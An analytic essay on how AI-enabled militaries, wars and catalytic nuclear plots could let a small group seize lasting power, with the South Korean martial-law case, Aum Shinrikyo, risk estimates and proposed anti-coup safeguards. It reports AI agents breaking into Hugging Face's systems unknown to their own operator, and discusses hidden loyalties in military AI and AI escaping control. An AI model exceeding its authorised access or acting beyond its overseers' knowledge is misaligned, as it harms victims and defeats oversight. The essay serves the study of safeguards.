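Aaron Friedberg, another political scientist, explained why in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000). Many Americans distrusted central government, and their political system gave them many ways to obstruct it. Congress resisted high taxes and refused to require military training for all young men. Private companies, not state arsenals, made most of the weapons. These limits pushed the country towards a strategy that made fewer demands on its people and relied on nuclear weapons and advanced technology.

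This is good evidence that a long military rivalry need not destroy a democracy, but it may be less reassuring about AI. Resistance worked in the Cold War partly because military power was expensive and visible, and a government that wanted more of it had to ask for taxes and conscripts. An automated army might need much less tax money and far fewer conscripts. The rulers of an automated state could also largely ignore their population, which the rulers Lasswell described would have needed to work for the war effort.

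### South Korea, December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. In a televised address, he accused liberal lawmakers of being "anti-state" North Korea sympathisers. His main complaints were that the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, had impeached senior officials and cut his budget. An order banned political activity, and the military had instructions to seize the assembly and election commission buildings.

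About two months earlier, drones had dropped propaganda leaflets over Pyongyang. North Korea said this happened three times in October and blamed the South, whose defence ministry would neither confirm nor deny it. According to KIOS's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026), tension rose sharply, but there was no fighting. Prosecutors later alleged that Yoon had ordered the flights to provoke an attack that would justify martial law.

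Yoon denied this. His lawyers said that nobody had briefed him on the mission and that the flights were a legitimate response to the thousands of rubbish-filled balloons North Korea had sent across the border. In June 2026, the Seoul Central District Court rejected both arguments. *Yoon convicted in North Korea drone case* (Yeo, 2026) reports that the court held the operation could not have gone ahead without the president's approval. The court also found that the head of military counterintelligence had discussed the timing and conditions for martial law with the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and had helped to keep the flights secret. It sentenced Yoon and Kim to 30 years in prison each. The Korea Herald's *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years over N. Korea drone operation* adds that some of the drones reportedly crashed near Pyongyang, which may have shown the North what they carried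 and which routes they flew.

On 4 December 2026, an appeals court reduced both sentences to 23 years. It ruled that the crime of benefiting the enemy requires actual harm to the country's military interests, a narrower reading than the lower court's. But it agreed with the lower court about the purpose of the flights, finding that Yoon had approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law and that it was meant to trigger North Korean provocations (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

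In the main case, which concerns martial law itself, a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) says that prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty and that the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027. Yoon maintains that he only wanted to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power.

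Martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours. Soldiers and police blocked the assembly, but 190 of its 300 members got inside and voted unanimously against the decree, which the cabinet then lifted. The Israel Democracy Institute credits a rapid public response, the efforts of parliamentary staff and "some hesitation within the security forces". When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it likewise said that the assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The commander of the special forces testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building, which Yoon denies, but the troops did not do so.

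The failure had at least two causes. North Korea did not respond to the provocation, so Yoon had to declare an emergency without an attack to justify it. A real exchange of fire would probably have made it harder for lawmakers to defy him, and some soldiers might have been more willing to obey. His forces also included many people who could see that they were pointing guns at elected politicians. If machines had guarded the doors and followed his orders exactly, the vote might not have taken place.

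The case also shows how few people it takes to start a provocation. The drones had no pilots aboard who might have refused to fly or been captured and questioned by the North. Trying to seize the assembly took far more people, and this was the part of the plan that failed.

### Who controls military AI in 2026

No army can yet do without soldiers. AI helped American forces choose and rank targets in the war with Iran, but people still did most of the work of carrying out the strikes. Drones in Ukraine can sometimes guide themselves over the last stretch to a target, but both sides have struggled to recruit enough troops. Anyone who wanted to use American forces for a coup would still have to persuade many people to take part.

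The rules for automated forces mostly concern whether a human is involved in using a weapon. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This may prevent accidents and some unlawful attacks, but it does much less to prevent a seizure of power. A system that waits for human approval meets the requirement even if the same person gives every approval, and a president planning a coup would willingly approve the orders himself.

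AI companies have tried to set limits of their own. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

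The government's position is reasonable in that voters choose the president and Congress but not the head of Anthropic. A company that can switch off an army's AI also has a kind of power that worries people who study coups. But a limit of "all lawful purposes" is only as strong as the law, and Rozenshtein's account of emergency powers suggests that a president can make a great deal lawful in a crisis, at least until a court disagrees. Anthropic's refusal added an obstacle to misuse, but a weak one, because the government can find another supplier or train its own model.

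The newest American arrangements concern companies more than the government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The accord, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Outside auditors might uncover hidden loyalties in AI systems, but they could not stop a president who openly commanded loyal ones. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. That may improve coordination in a crisis, but Clayton is the president's own appointee. Congress and the courts would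 need their own access to information about military AI to check the president effectively.

### What pushes power towards a few people, and what spreads it

An emergency is most likely to concentrate power when the government can present its domestic opponents as part of the threat. This fits the finding that civil wars harm democracy while wars between states generally do not. It is also why Yoon tried to link the opposition to North Korea. A foreign war is more dangerous to democracy if the government can plausibly claim that the enemy has agents everywhere. AI could make such claims easier to believe, since a cyberattack may come from inside the country and ordinary citizens cannot check who did it.

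Power is more likely to spread when the government needs the cooperation of many people who can refuse. Suppose a plan requires ten commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If automation reduces the number to two, the chance rises to 64%. Real commanders do not decide independently, as Singh's account of coups suggests, but a plan that needs fewer of them is still easier to carry out.

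The outcome also depends on whether the legislature can still meet and the courts can still see the evidence. South Korea's lawmakers had the legal power to cancel martial law and were able to use it within hours. A similar power would be much less effective if the leader's own AI produced all the evidence about the threat, or if the emergency let the leader close the legislature. Time limits on emergency powers also help, because they force a leader to ask for renewal after the fear has faded.

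These conditions suggest that a large war could either spread power or concentrate it, depending on when it came. A long war fought today would still require millions of soldiers and workers, who might demand something in return, as they did after 1918. If an automated army fought the same war, soldiers and workers would have much less to bargain with. The most dangerous period may be the transition to automated armies, which a war would speed up.

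## Whether a small group could provoke such a war and rule what remains

The presidents, officers and company heads in the earlier scenarios all start with a high office, loyal troops, a powerful AI or some other advantage. A group with no army might still hope to gain from a war that others fought. It might trick two nuclear powers into attacking each other, or release a weapon of mass destruction, and expect to govern the survivors. AI could make it easier to cause such a catastrophe without making it much easier to rule afterwards.

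### How a third party could start a nuclear war

During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately provoke a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this a catalytic war, because a catalyst sets off a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Nobody ever started one, and many experts thought the idea was unworkable.

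James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) that AI has made it more plausible for a third party to provoke a nuclear war between other countries. He says the third party no longer needs a bomb of its own, because it can manipulate the information that leaders rely on in a crisis. For this to work, a government has to believe that an attack has happened or is about to happen, blame the wrong country, and retaliate before anyone corrects the mistake.

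Johnson gives fictional examples in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. In one, a private group carries out cyberattacks on two rival states, and each state thinks the other is responsible. In another, the group floods the internet with false satellite images of one country's mobile missile launchers on the move, and the other country's generals press for a strike before they can check the images. He also imagines hackers leaking a forged video of military commanders planning a surprise attack into a rival's intelligence system. Johnson worries that officers trust such systems too readily, so a forgery that deceived the software might deceive them too.

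In 2016, a website published a crude fake story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that his country had them too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false, which was enough to end the matter. The episode shows how easily a senior politician can believe a fake, but the minister's response fell far short of a missile launch, and Pakistan was not in a crisis with Israel at the time.

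Anyone attempting such a plot has to fool a government with satellites, spies and ways of contacting the country it suspects, whereas a leader who stages an attack to justify emergency powers at home only has to fool the public. Johnson accepts that the government might expose a forgery in time, or that the accused state might reassure it privately. He thinks the danger is greatest when two countries already expect the worst of each other, as India and Pakistan did in 2019.

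Any single attempt is unlikely to succeed because every step has to go right. Suppose a group has a 30% chance of making a government believe in a false attack, a 50% chance that the government then blames the intended country, and a 10% chance that it retaliates with nuclear weapons before learning the truth. The plot then has a 1.5% chance of working. If the group could try 20 times with the same odds, the chance of at least one success would be about 26%. AI might make repeated attempts easier, but each failure would give investigators more evidence and make governments more suspicious of the next alarm.

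The weakest point in such plots is that a government must still decide to go to war, as the economist Thomas Schelling recognized in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," he wrote, and he thought the same was true of mischief by a third party. A government makes a hasty decision if it expects to lose its weapons by waiting. If its weapons can survive an attack, it can take time to find out what happened, and its rival, knowing this, has less reason to panic.

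### How long it takes to find out who attacked

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how slowly the truth can emerge. AI agents broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI but said the company did not know which model was behind it. According to its technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July and concluded the next day that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this on 21 July.

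Hugging Face quickly worked out what the attackers had done by using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. But this analysis did not identify the attacker. OpenAI provided that answer four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nine days after the break-in began. The two companies' first accounts still differed materially on how the agents had got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

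Nobody had tried to frame anyone else for the attack on Hugging Face. A group planning a catalytic war would leave false clues, and it would never come forward as OpenAI did. But a government has intelligence agencies and allies that a company lacks. Hugging Face also had no reason to name a culprit quickly. It reported the attack to the police and closed its security gaps.

The most worrying detail may be that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. If Hugging Face had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI was responsible, a manager might honestly have said no. Governments rely on direct contact to calm a crisis, but a denial is less reassuring if the person giving it may not know what their country's AI has been doing. An innocent government would find it harder to clear its name, which would help someone trying to start a catalytic war.

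Faster investigations would help less than governments waiting longer before they decide. Suppose investigators take ten days on average to identify an attacker, and are as likely to succeed on one day as on any other. The chance that they have identified the attacker after *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). A government that decides within half an hour has a 0.2% chance of knowing who attacked before it decides, while one that waits a month has a 95% chance. If better AI cut the average to one day, the chance within half an hour would still be only about 2%, but it would reach 95% after three days.

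A government can wait before launching its weapons only if they are safe from attack. American and Russian leaders have missile submarines that could retaliate weeks later. Johnson is more concerned about countries with weaker command systems, such as North Korea, Pakistan and India. Fear that AI will make a disarming first strike possible could leave more governments feeling unable to wait, whether or not such a strike would work.

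### The group that tried

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the closest real case to the extreme scenario. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, was a former yoga teacher who predicted that the world would soon end in war. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first said that he and his followers could prevent the catastrophe, later that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it.

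Few private groups have had as many resources as Aum. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports that Aum's wealth grew from about $4.3 million in 1989, when Tokyo recognised it as a religion, to more than $1 billion in 1995. Recognition gave it tax breaks and made the authorities very reluctant to investigate it. Aum had tens of thousands of members, many of them in Russia. It recruited scientists, and some of its members worked in the Japanese police and armed forces.

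Aum first tried to gain power lawfully. Asahara and 24 of his closest followers stood for parliament in 1990, and all lost badly. Asahara received 1,700 of about 500,000 votes, which suggests that even some of his own followers did not vote for him. After that, the group gave up on ordinary politics and put much more effort into weapons.

Asahara had predicted that the United States and Japan would go to war in 1997. Documents the police seized suggested he had moved the date to November 1995, and Japanese officials told the Senate investigators they feared that Aum itself meant to start the war. According to police leaks reported in Time's *Shoko Asahara*, the group planned to attack government buildings, parliament and the Imperial Palace that November to set off a world war, then overpower the Japanese armed forces and take control of the country.

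Officials' fears and police leaks don't prove there was a plan. Accounts differ about what Asahara wanted, and he may never have decided whether he was ending the world or taking it over. The Los Angeles Times (1999) described a nuclear holocaust that only he and his disciples would survive. The Senate staff thought the group expected to emerge as "the supreme power in Japan". After predicting the country's collapse, Asahara said that "reviving the nation" was one of his goals.

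In March 1995, Aum released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Tokyo Weekender's *On This Day in Japan Aum's Sarin Gas Attack* puts the toll at 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured, slightly higher than early reports. According to an interview in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, the group improvised the attack after learning of a coming police raid, months before it had meant to act. Police raided Aum's buildings two days after the attack and arrested hundreds of people. Between 80% and 90% of the members then left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

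### Why Aum failed, and where AI might have helped

Aum's biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, although the group spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes and made repeated attempts. Bleek thinks any one of several mistakes would have been enough to make the group fail. He stresses that its members lacked the practical skill that comes from working with living organisms. Danzig, the former Navy secretary, reached the same conclusion after he and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that he thought trained people could produce chemical weapons by following instructions but that biological ones required a "hands-on feel".

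AI could reduce a group's need for expert advice and point out mistakes its members missed. It is less clear that AI advice can replace hands-on practice. Aum was also impatient and paid little attention to technical problems, so it might have ignored a good adviser. But Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept. Aum's failure is therefore better evidence that such weapons are hard to make than that later groups will also fail.

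AI might also reduce the number of people who have to know about a plot. About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out the crimes, while many others helped staff the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were for. If machines did the supporting work, fewer people might become suspicious or defect. But this would have made little difference to Aum before 1995, because the police were slow to act on the evidence they already had. They had taken samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

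Aum also had no convincing way to turn a massacre in Tokyo into a war. Japan and the United States were allies, and neither had any reason to blame the other. Asahara tried to create a false enemy in 1994 by claiming that Japanese and American aircraft were spraying his followers with poison gas, and the group made a video about the supposed attacks. AI could produce far more convincing evidence today, but both governments would still know they had not sent the aircraft.

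Even if the war had come, Aum would have struggled to rule. Asahara predicted that nine out of ten people in Japan's large cities would die. If the same share had died nationwide, about 12 million people would have survived, or more than 1,000 for each of Aum's roughly 10,000 members in Japan. Some survivors would have been armed soldiers and police officers. Aum had planned to defeat them with its own tanks and fighter jets, but the police found no such force when they raided the group.

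### What a nuclear war would leave

A nuclear war could kill most of humanity without leaving a small group in charge. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and that one between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion and leave nearly three billion alive. Most of the deaths would come from starvation, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world.

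These estimates are very uncertain. They depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the air for years. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by Jon Reisner, calculated in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot that high than others had assumed. The death toll also depends on whether countries keep trading food and how quickly farmers adapt.

The damage would be uneven, which matters more to a group that hopes to rule. Xia and colleagues found that Australia, for example, would be much better able to feed its people than most countries in the northern hemisphere. A country that stayed out of the war could also keep its government, army and power stations. A few hundred people coming out of a shelter would face whole states that had survived and had strong reason to find out who started the war.

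If a small group released a disease instead of provoking a war, power stations and factories would still be standing, but many of the people who run them would be dead, ill or in hiding. The group also could not control where the disease spread, and surviving governments would still have their weapons.

### Why a shelter does not make a government

Governments have spent decades preparing to survive a nuclear war. The United States built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, and kept it ready for about thirty years, until the *Washington Post* revealed it in 1992. Britain built an underground headquarters near Corsham, in the west of England, with room for about 4,000 people. These projects suggest that a rich organisation can hide a shelter for a long time and keep a few people alive in it.

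Besides keeping leaders alive, the planners had to make sure that officials could communicate and that everyone knew who should take over if the president or prime minister died. On 11 September 2001, the American government put some of its plans into effect and moved senior officials to protected sites. President Bush, aboard Air Force One, still had trouble communicating with Washington, although the attacks had left nearly all of the country's telephones and power stations undamaged. No government has had to use such plans after a nuclear attack.

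Continuity plans also rely on people outside the shelter being willing to obey. A surviving minister can command police and army units because they recognise the office. A cult leader or company head would have no such authority, and survivors might blame them for the war. The plans are therefore most useful to people who already hold high office. They could also help an official seize power, since a catastrophe might leave that person as the only recognised authority in contact with the army and prevent the legislature from meeting.

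### Whether machines could replace obedient people

Advanced AI could weaken the objection that nobody would obey the group. If AI and robots did the work of soldiers, officials and farmers, as Davidson and his co-authors imagine for a coup, the group would need few willing subjects. It might not need to govern most of the survivors. It could hold a small territory with farms, mines and a power station, and keep everyone else out until it was strong enough to expand.

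The AI systems and robots would depend on infrastructure and trade that a large war might destroy. Data centres need steady electricity, and robots need batteries, motors and spare parts from many countries. The most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, where a war between the United States and China might well begin. Even if TSMC's factories survived, they could not run for long without imported chemicals and equipment.

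A stockpile of chips might last a group for many years. Suppose the group could not replace any chips and 10% of those remaining failed each year. It would have 59% of them after five years and 35% after ten. If it needed only a tenth of its original computing power to run its territory, the stockpile would last about 22 years. A broken transformer or a lack of robot parts could stop the group much sooner, within days or months.

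A war would destroy things the group depended on unless it had first built a self-sufficient economy, in which machines mined the materials, generated the power and repaired one another. Nobody has the industrial base for that today, and a group that did would be so powerful that it might not need a war. A war would be most useful while the group could supply itself but was still too weak to face intact states. That period might be short, and the group would find it hard to hide so much industry.

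### Who could do it

A cult or terrorist group might help to start a catastrophe by forging evidence or carrying out an attack that one state blamed on another, but it would be very unlikely to rule afterwards because it has no army or legal authority. A group like Aum Shinrikyo would still be dangerous, because it might go ahead even if its plan to rule made no sense. Wealthy people with private shelters are more likely to survive, but until machines can protect them, they will depend on guards who could take over the shelters.

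The leaders of an AI company are better placed because they have the technology. But their data centres are easy to find and have already been targets in war, and the biggest are in countries that would probably be fighting. The company would have to move its AI, its power supply and its robots somewhere safe before the war, which would be hard to explain to its employees and its government.

Senior officials and military officers in a country at war could have both a protected headquarters and a recognised right to give orders. They could plausibly take control of what remained of their country, but they would rule over famine and ruined industry. They would also have little reason to start the war to gain that control, since a foreign threat could give them much of the same power without destroying the country.

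The best-placed actor is probably the leader of a country that provokes a war between its rivals and stays out of it. Cold War strategists feared something similar. The country would need to feed itself, keep its power stations running, and have enough chips and spare parts to manage without imports. To rule without wide consent, the leader would also need an automated army, which no country has yet. Even then, the leader might not escape retaliation, because a submarine from one of the ruined countries might still be at sea when its crew learned who had started the war.

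## How risk analyses count this route, and where safeguards conflict

A war that leaves a few people in power is both a catastrophe and a seizure of power, but most lists of AI dangers have separate entries for the two, so anyone estimating the risk has to decide where to count such a war. Safeguards can also conflict for governments, because some measures that make a war less likely make a seizure of power easier.

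### Where the main analyses put it

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* splits this route between two parts of a long list. MacAskill and Moorhouse put wars caused by a shifting balance of power under "highly destructive technologies", alongside new biological weapons and larger nuclear arsenals. They put military power grabs under power concentration, alongside economic dominance and early claims on scarce resources. They don't trace how such a war might lead to a military power grab.

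Drone swarms are hard to classify under this division. MacAskill and Moorhouse list them as a destructive technology and calculate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A terrorist might want such a swarm for mass killing, but it would be at least as useful to someone who wanted to rule because, unlike a disease, it could spare the people its owner wanted to spare.

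80,000 Hours sorts the routes to extreme power concentration into power grabs, economic forces, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening. It treats war mainly as a source of pressure, since rivalry between great powers might make armies rush to deploy autonomous weapons. This covers conflict as a justification fairly well. It also suggests that an actor with an overwhelming lead in AI might overpower the rest of the world, perhaps with a military force built in secret, but it says little about how such a conflict would start or what its aftermath would be.

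The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. One is an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but can never escape a terrible form of society. Ord treats great-power war as a risk factor, which raises the chance of such catastrophes without necessarily being one itself. His scheme therefore covers a war that ends in permanent world tyranny, but it is less suited to a tyranny that lasts forty years or controls only one country.

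MacAskill and Moorhouse use a lower threshold. They count a development as a "grand challenge" if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between human extinction and a near-perfect civilisation. A regime that permanently seized 1% of all resources could qualify. So could a world dictatorship, even if there were a very small chance that a revolution would overthrow it.

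Rendall and colleagues think a race between the United States and China carries three risks: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI. They mostly treat each country as a single actor, and devote one sentence to the possibility that an American monopoly on superintelligence would empower dictators inside the United States. Without that sentence, a race that left most Americans under a dictator would count as an American victory.

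The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It covers loss of control and several capabilities that matter for this route, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Coups and wars between great powers are not among its main headings, so readers have to piece this route together from separate sections.

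*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names loss of control, misuse, war, and "lock-in", in which a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent, as its core risks. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone. They rate several possible policies separately on each risk, so a policy can score badly on both war and lock-in, but the ratings do not show how often one would lead to the other.

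### Multiplying the five steps

Suppose the five steps have the chances below. All the numbers are invented, and each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| An actor gains an AI capability that others lack | 30% |
| A catastrophic conflict begins | 20% |
| The actor's side wins | 30% |
| A small group controls that side | 50% |
| Its control lasts | 50% |

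The chance of the whole sequence is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 220, even though none of the steps looks far-fetched.

A change to one step changes the total in the same proportion. If the chance of a conflict is 40%, the total doubles to 0.9%. If the group wants the war only as an excuse to take over at home, its side only has to survive. That might have a 90% chance, which would triple the total to 1.35%. But if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will keep protecting weaker states, the chance of winning a world war might be only 1%. The total would then be 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700. Disagreement about second-strike capability alone can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 30.

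Modest errors in each step also compound. If the true chance of every step is 1.5 times the figure in the table, the total is 3.4%. If every figure in the table is too high by the same factor, the total is 0.06%. A single figure such as 0.45% therefore looks much more precise than it is.

An analyst has to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a small group would have a 10% chance of controlling the state in peacetime, but a 50% chance after a war in which the leader had automated the army. An analyst who used the peacetime figure would get a total of 0.09% instead of 0.45%, and would miss the main reason to worry about the war.

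Multiplication can also make an outcome look too unlikely. Almost any scenario has a low probability once it is divided into enough steps, but the same outcome could come about in another country, or through a company head instead of a president. If four such scenarios each had a 0.45% chance and no two could happen together, the chance of one happening would be 1.8%.

A risk of 0.45% could still deserve a lot of attention. Suppose a lasting seizure of power would destroy half of the future's potential value, and good safeguards would halve the chance of it. The safeguards would then be worth 0.0045 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.11% of that value, which is just above the 0.1% threshold that MacAskill and Moorhouse set for a grand challenge.

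### Counting the same war twice, or not at all

In the illustration, the chance of a catastrophic conflict in which one side has a lead in AI is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a small group seizes lasting power without any such conflict. The total chance of a seizure is then 2.45%, because conflicts that end in a seizure add 0.45 points. An analyst who adds the 6% for conflict to the 2.45% for seizure counts those 0.45 points twice and gets 8.45%, but the chance that at least one of the two happens is 8%.

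If a war kills 100 million people and leaves a dictatorship behind, an estimate of the total harm should count both the deaths and the dictatorship. But it should not count the loss of humanity's whole future twice, once for the war and once for the dictatorship.

Analysts could also leave the overlap out. If people who study war stop when the fighting ends, and people who study coups assume a country at peace, neither group will count a seizure of power that follows a war. This seems the more likely mistake at present, because few of the main analyses cover who governs after a war.

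Davidson and colleagues note that plotters might later lose power to the AI that helped them, so the risk of losing control to AI overlaps with the risks of war and of a human seizure of power. The same events could then appear three times on a list of risks.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of this risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. By his estimate, then, great-power war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points. The one in six already includes those points, under headings such as AI and engineered pandemics, so adding them to it would count them twice. They also cover every way such a war could contribute to an existential catastrophe, and most of those ways don't involve a small group taking power.

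Other figures measure a single step or a different danger:

- Davidson's "very made up" 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States includes coups without a war.
- Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. This is relevant to whether a leader could do without soldiers, but one weapon is not an army.
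- In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI. That is some evidence about how large a lead could become, but not about who would have it.
- In the same survey, 40% of the researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, as Rendall and colleagues report. This concerns AI with aims of its own.

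Multiplying these figures would not give the chance of the whole route, because they come from different people, refer to different dates, and are not conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

### Keeping the weapons out of a few hands

Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose address the fourth step, in which a small group gains control of the state. These safeguards are meant to prevent anyone from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. One design keeps the ordinary chain of command, with junior officers each in charge of a small number of autonomous weapons, so that a general can use a large force only by persuading many people. Another lets a large force act together but requires several people to approve its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

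Requiring several approvals need not make an army helpless in an emergency. Suppose each official has a 5% chance of approving an illegal order and a 10% chance of being out of reach in a crisis, and that the officials act independently:

| Rule | Chance that an illegal order gets approval | Chance that too few officials are in reach |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 5% | 10% |
| Three officials must all agree | 0.01% | 27% |
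| Any two of three must agree | 0.7% | 3% |

In this example, letting any two of three officials decide is better than relying on one, both for preventing abuse and for responding quickly. But the officials would not act independently if a president had chosen all three for their loyalty, so who appoints them matters at least as much as how many there are.

More tentatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. The weapons could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers could deal with a rebellion. The rule might survive a war because it would barely hinder the fight against a foreign enemy. But a leader could try to get around it by describing domestic opponents as enemy agents, much as Yoon called South Korean lawmakers North Korean sympathisers. The weapons would need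 a way to check such claims that was outside the leader's control.

The Forethought researchers also want each weapon to have a remote off-switch that works even if the AI disobeys. This would protect against hidden loyalties and against AI that escaped control. But an enemy who learned to use the switch could disable the army, so officers might want to remove it just when the risk of a coup was highest.

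They recommend buying weapons from several suppliers, so that no single company could subvert the whole force. The suppliers must also use AI from different developers, because otherwise one developer could compromise all their products. Even then, a plotter who corrupted one of five equal suppliers would control 20% of the weapons, twice the share that Davidson thinks might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. So the other 80% would need instructions to resist a coup, or to obey people who would.

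Even if an AI is designed to follow the law, somebody has to decide what the law means. Davidson and colleagues consider three ways to handle unclear cases, each with a problem. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people may have intentions that nobody else can see. If it obeys a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text itself, someone may find a loophole. They suggest testing systems in advance on a huge number of strange and controversial cases. That would probably catch many mistakes, but an emergency can change the law itself, and a president might lawfully gain powers that the tests didn't cover.

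One proposed safeguard against hidden loyalties is an audit in which independent experts can examine a model's inner workings, training data, training code, and the history of changes to that code. A developer could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies of it in several safe places. Later tampering with the model would change the fingerprint. Security would have to hold against the company's own senior executives, who could otherwise demand access to a version without safeguards.

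A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these safeguards. But Davidson and colleagues think many people would not plan a coup from the start and would attempt one only if they found it easy, so even removable safeguards would help. Other powerful people would also have reason to defend the safeguards, because they could lose power in a coup.

War would test this argument severely. The safeguards most likely to last are those that also help an army fight. Several suppliers and regular fingerprint checks, for example, make it harder for a foreign enemy to disable or corrupt the whole force at once. Extra approvals and long audits mainly cause delay, so a frightened legislature might agree to suspend them. Deciding in peacetime how these rules should work in a war would be safer than relying on people to defend peacetime rules during one.

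### Making an attack less tempting

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy addresses the second and third steps, the start of a conflict and victory in it. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's rapidly improving AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. It draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less nervous as they gained forces that could survive an attack.

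In the earlier example of two states disputing a stake of 100, the weaker state attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 50% to 5%. Fighting immediately was worth 40 to it. Suppose better defences limited the fall to 42%, and the state could expect a later settlement in line with its strength. Waiting would then be worth about 42, so it would have no reason to attack. Resilience can therefore prevent war even if the rival still wins the race.

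This seems a sensible precaution because it helps under many assumptions about how fast AI will improve. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also for RAND, adds an economic argument. He expects AI accidents to be costly, and a country that copes with them slightly better could build up a decisive competitive advantage over time. A government might therefore invest in resilience even if it thought war was unlikely.

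But resilience does little about the fourth step. Data centres that can survive a foreign attack are harder for anyone to shut down if a dictator takes control of them. If the main defence against automated enemy forces is an automated army, the strategy could supply the weapons for a coup. A country that followed AGI Rideout would need Forethought's rules about who could command those weapons.

### Agreements that rivals can check

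International restraint addresses the first step, since it could prevent any country from gaining a large lead. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could build it now and decide later whether to use it. If they used it, the halt might have to last decades while researchers learned how to make advanced AI safe.

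Governments could monitor large AI projects partly by tracking specialised chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that states may not accept as much inspection as an agreement needs, and that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. They are more hopeful about joint research on safety. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

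This precedent is especially relevant to a seizure of power because the locks protected each country from its own officers as well as from terrorists. A government could share methods for preventing a small group from hijacking military AI, and doing so would not give its rival a better weapon. Each country would also have less reason to fear that a usurper would suddenly control the other's forces.

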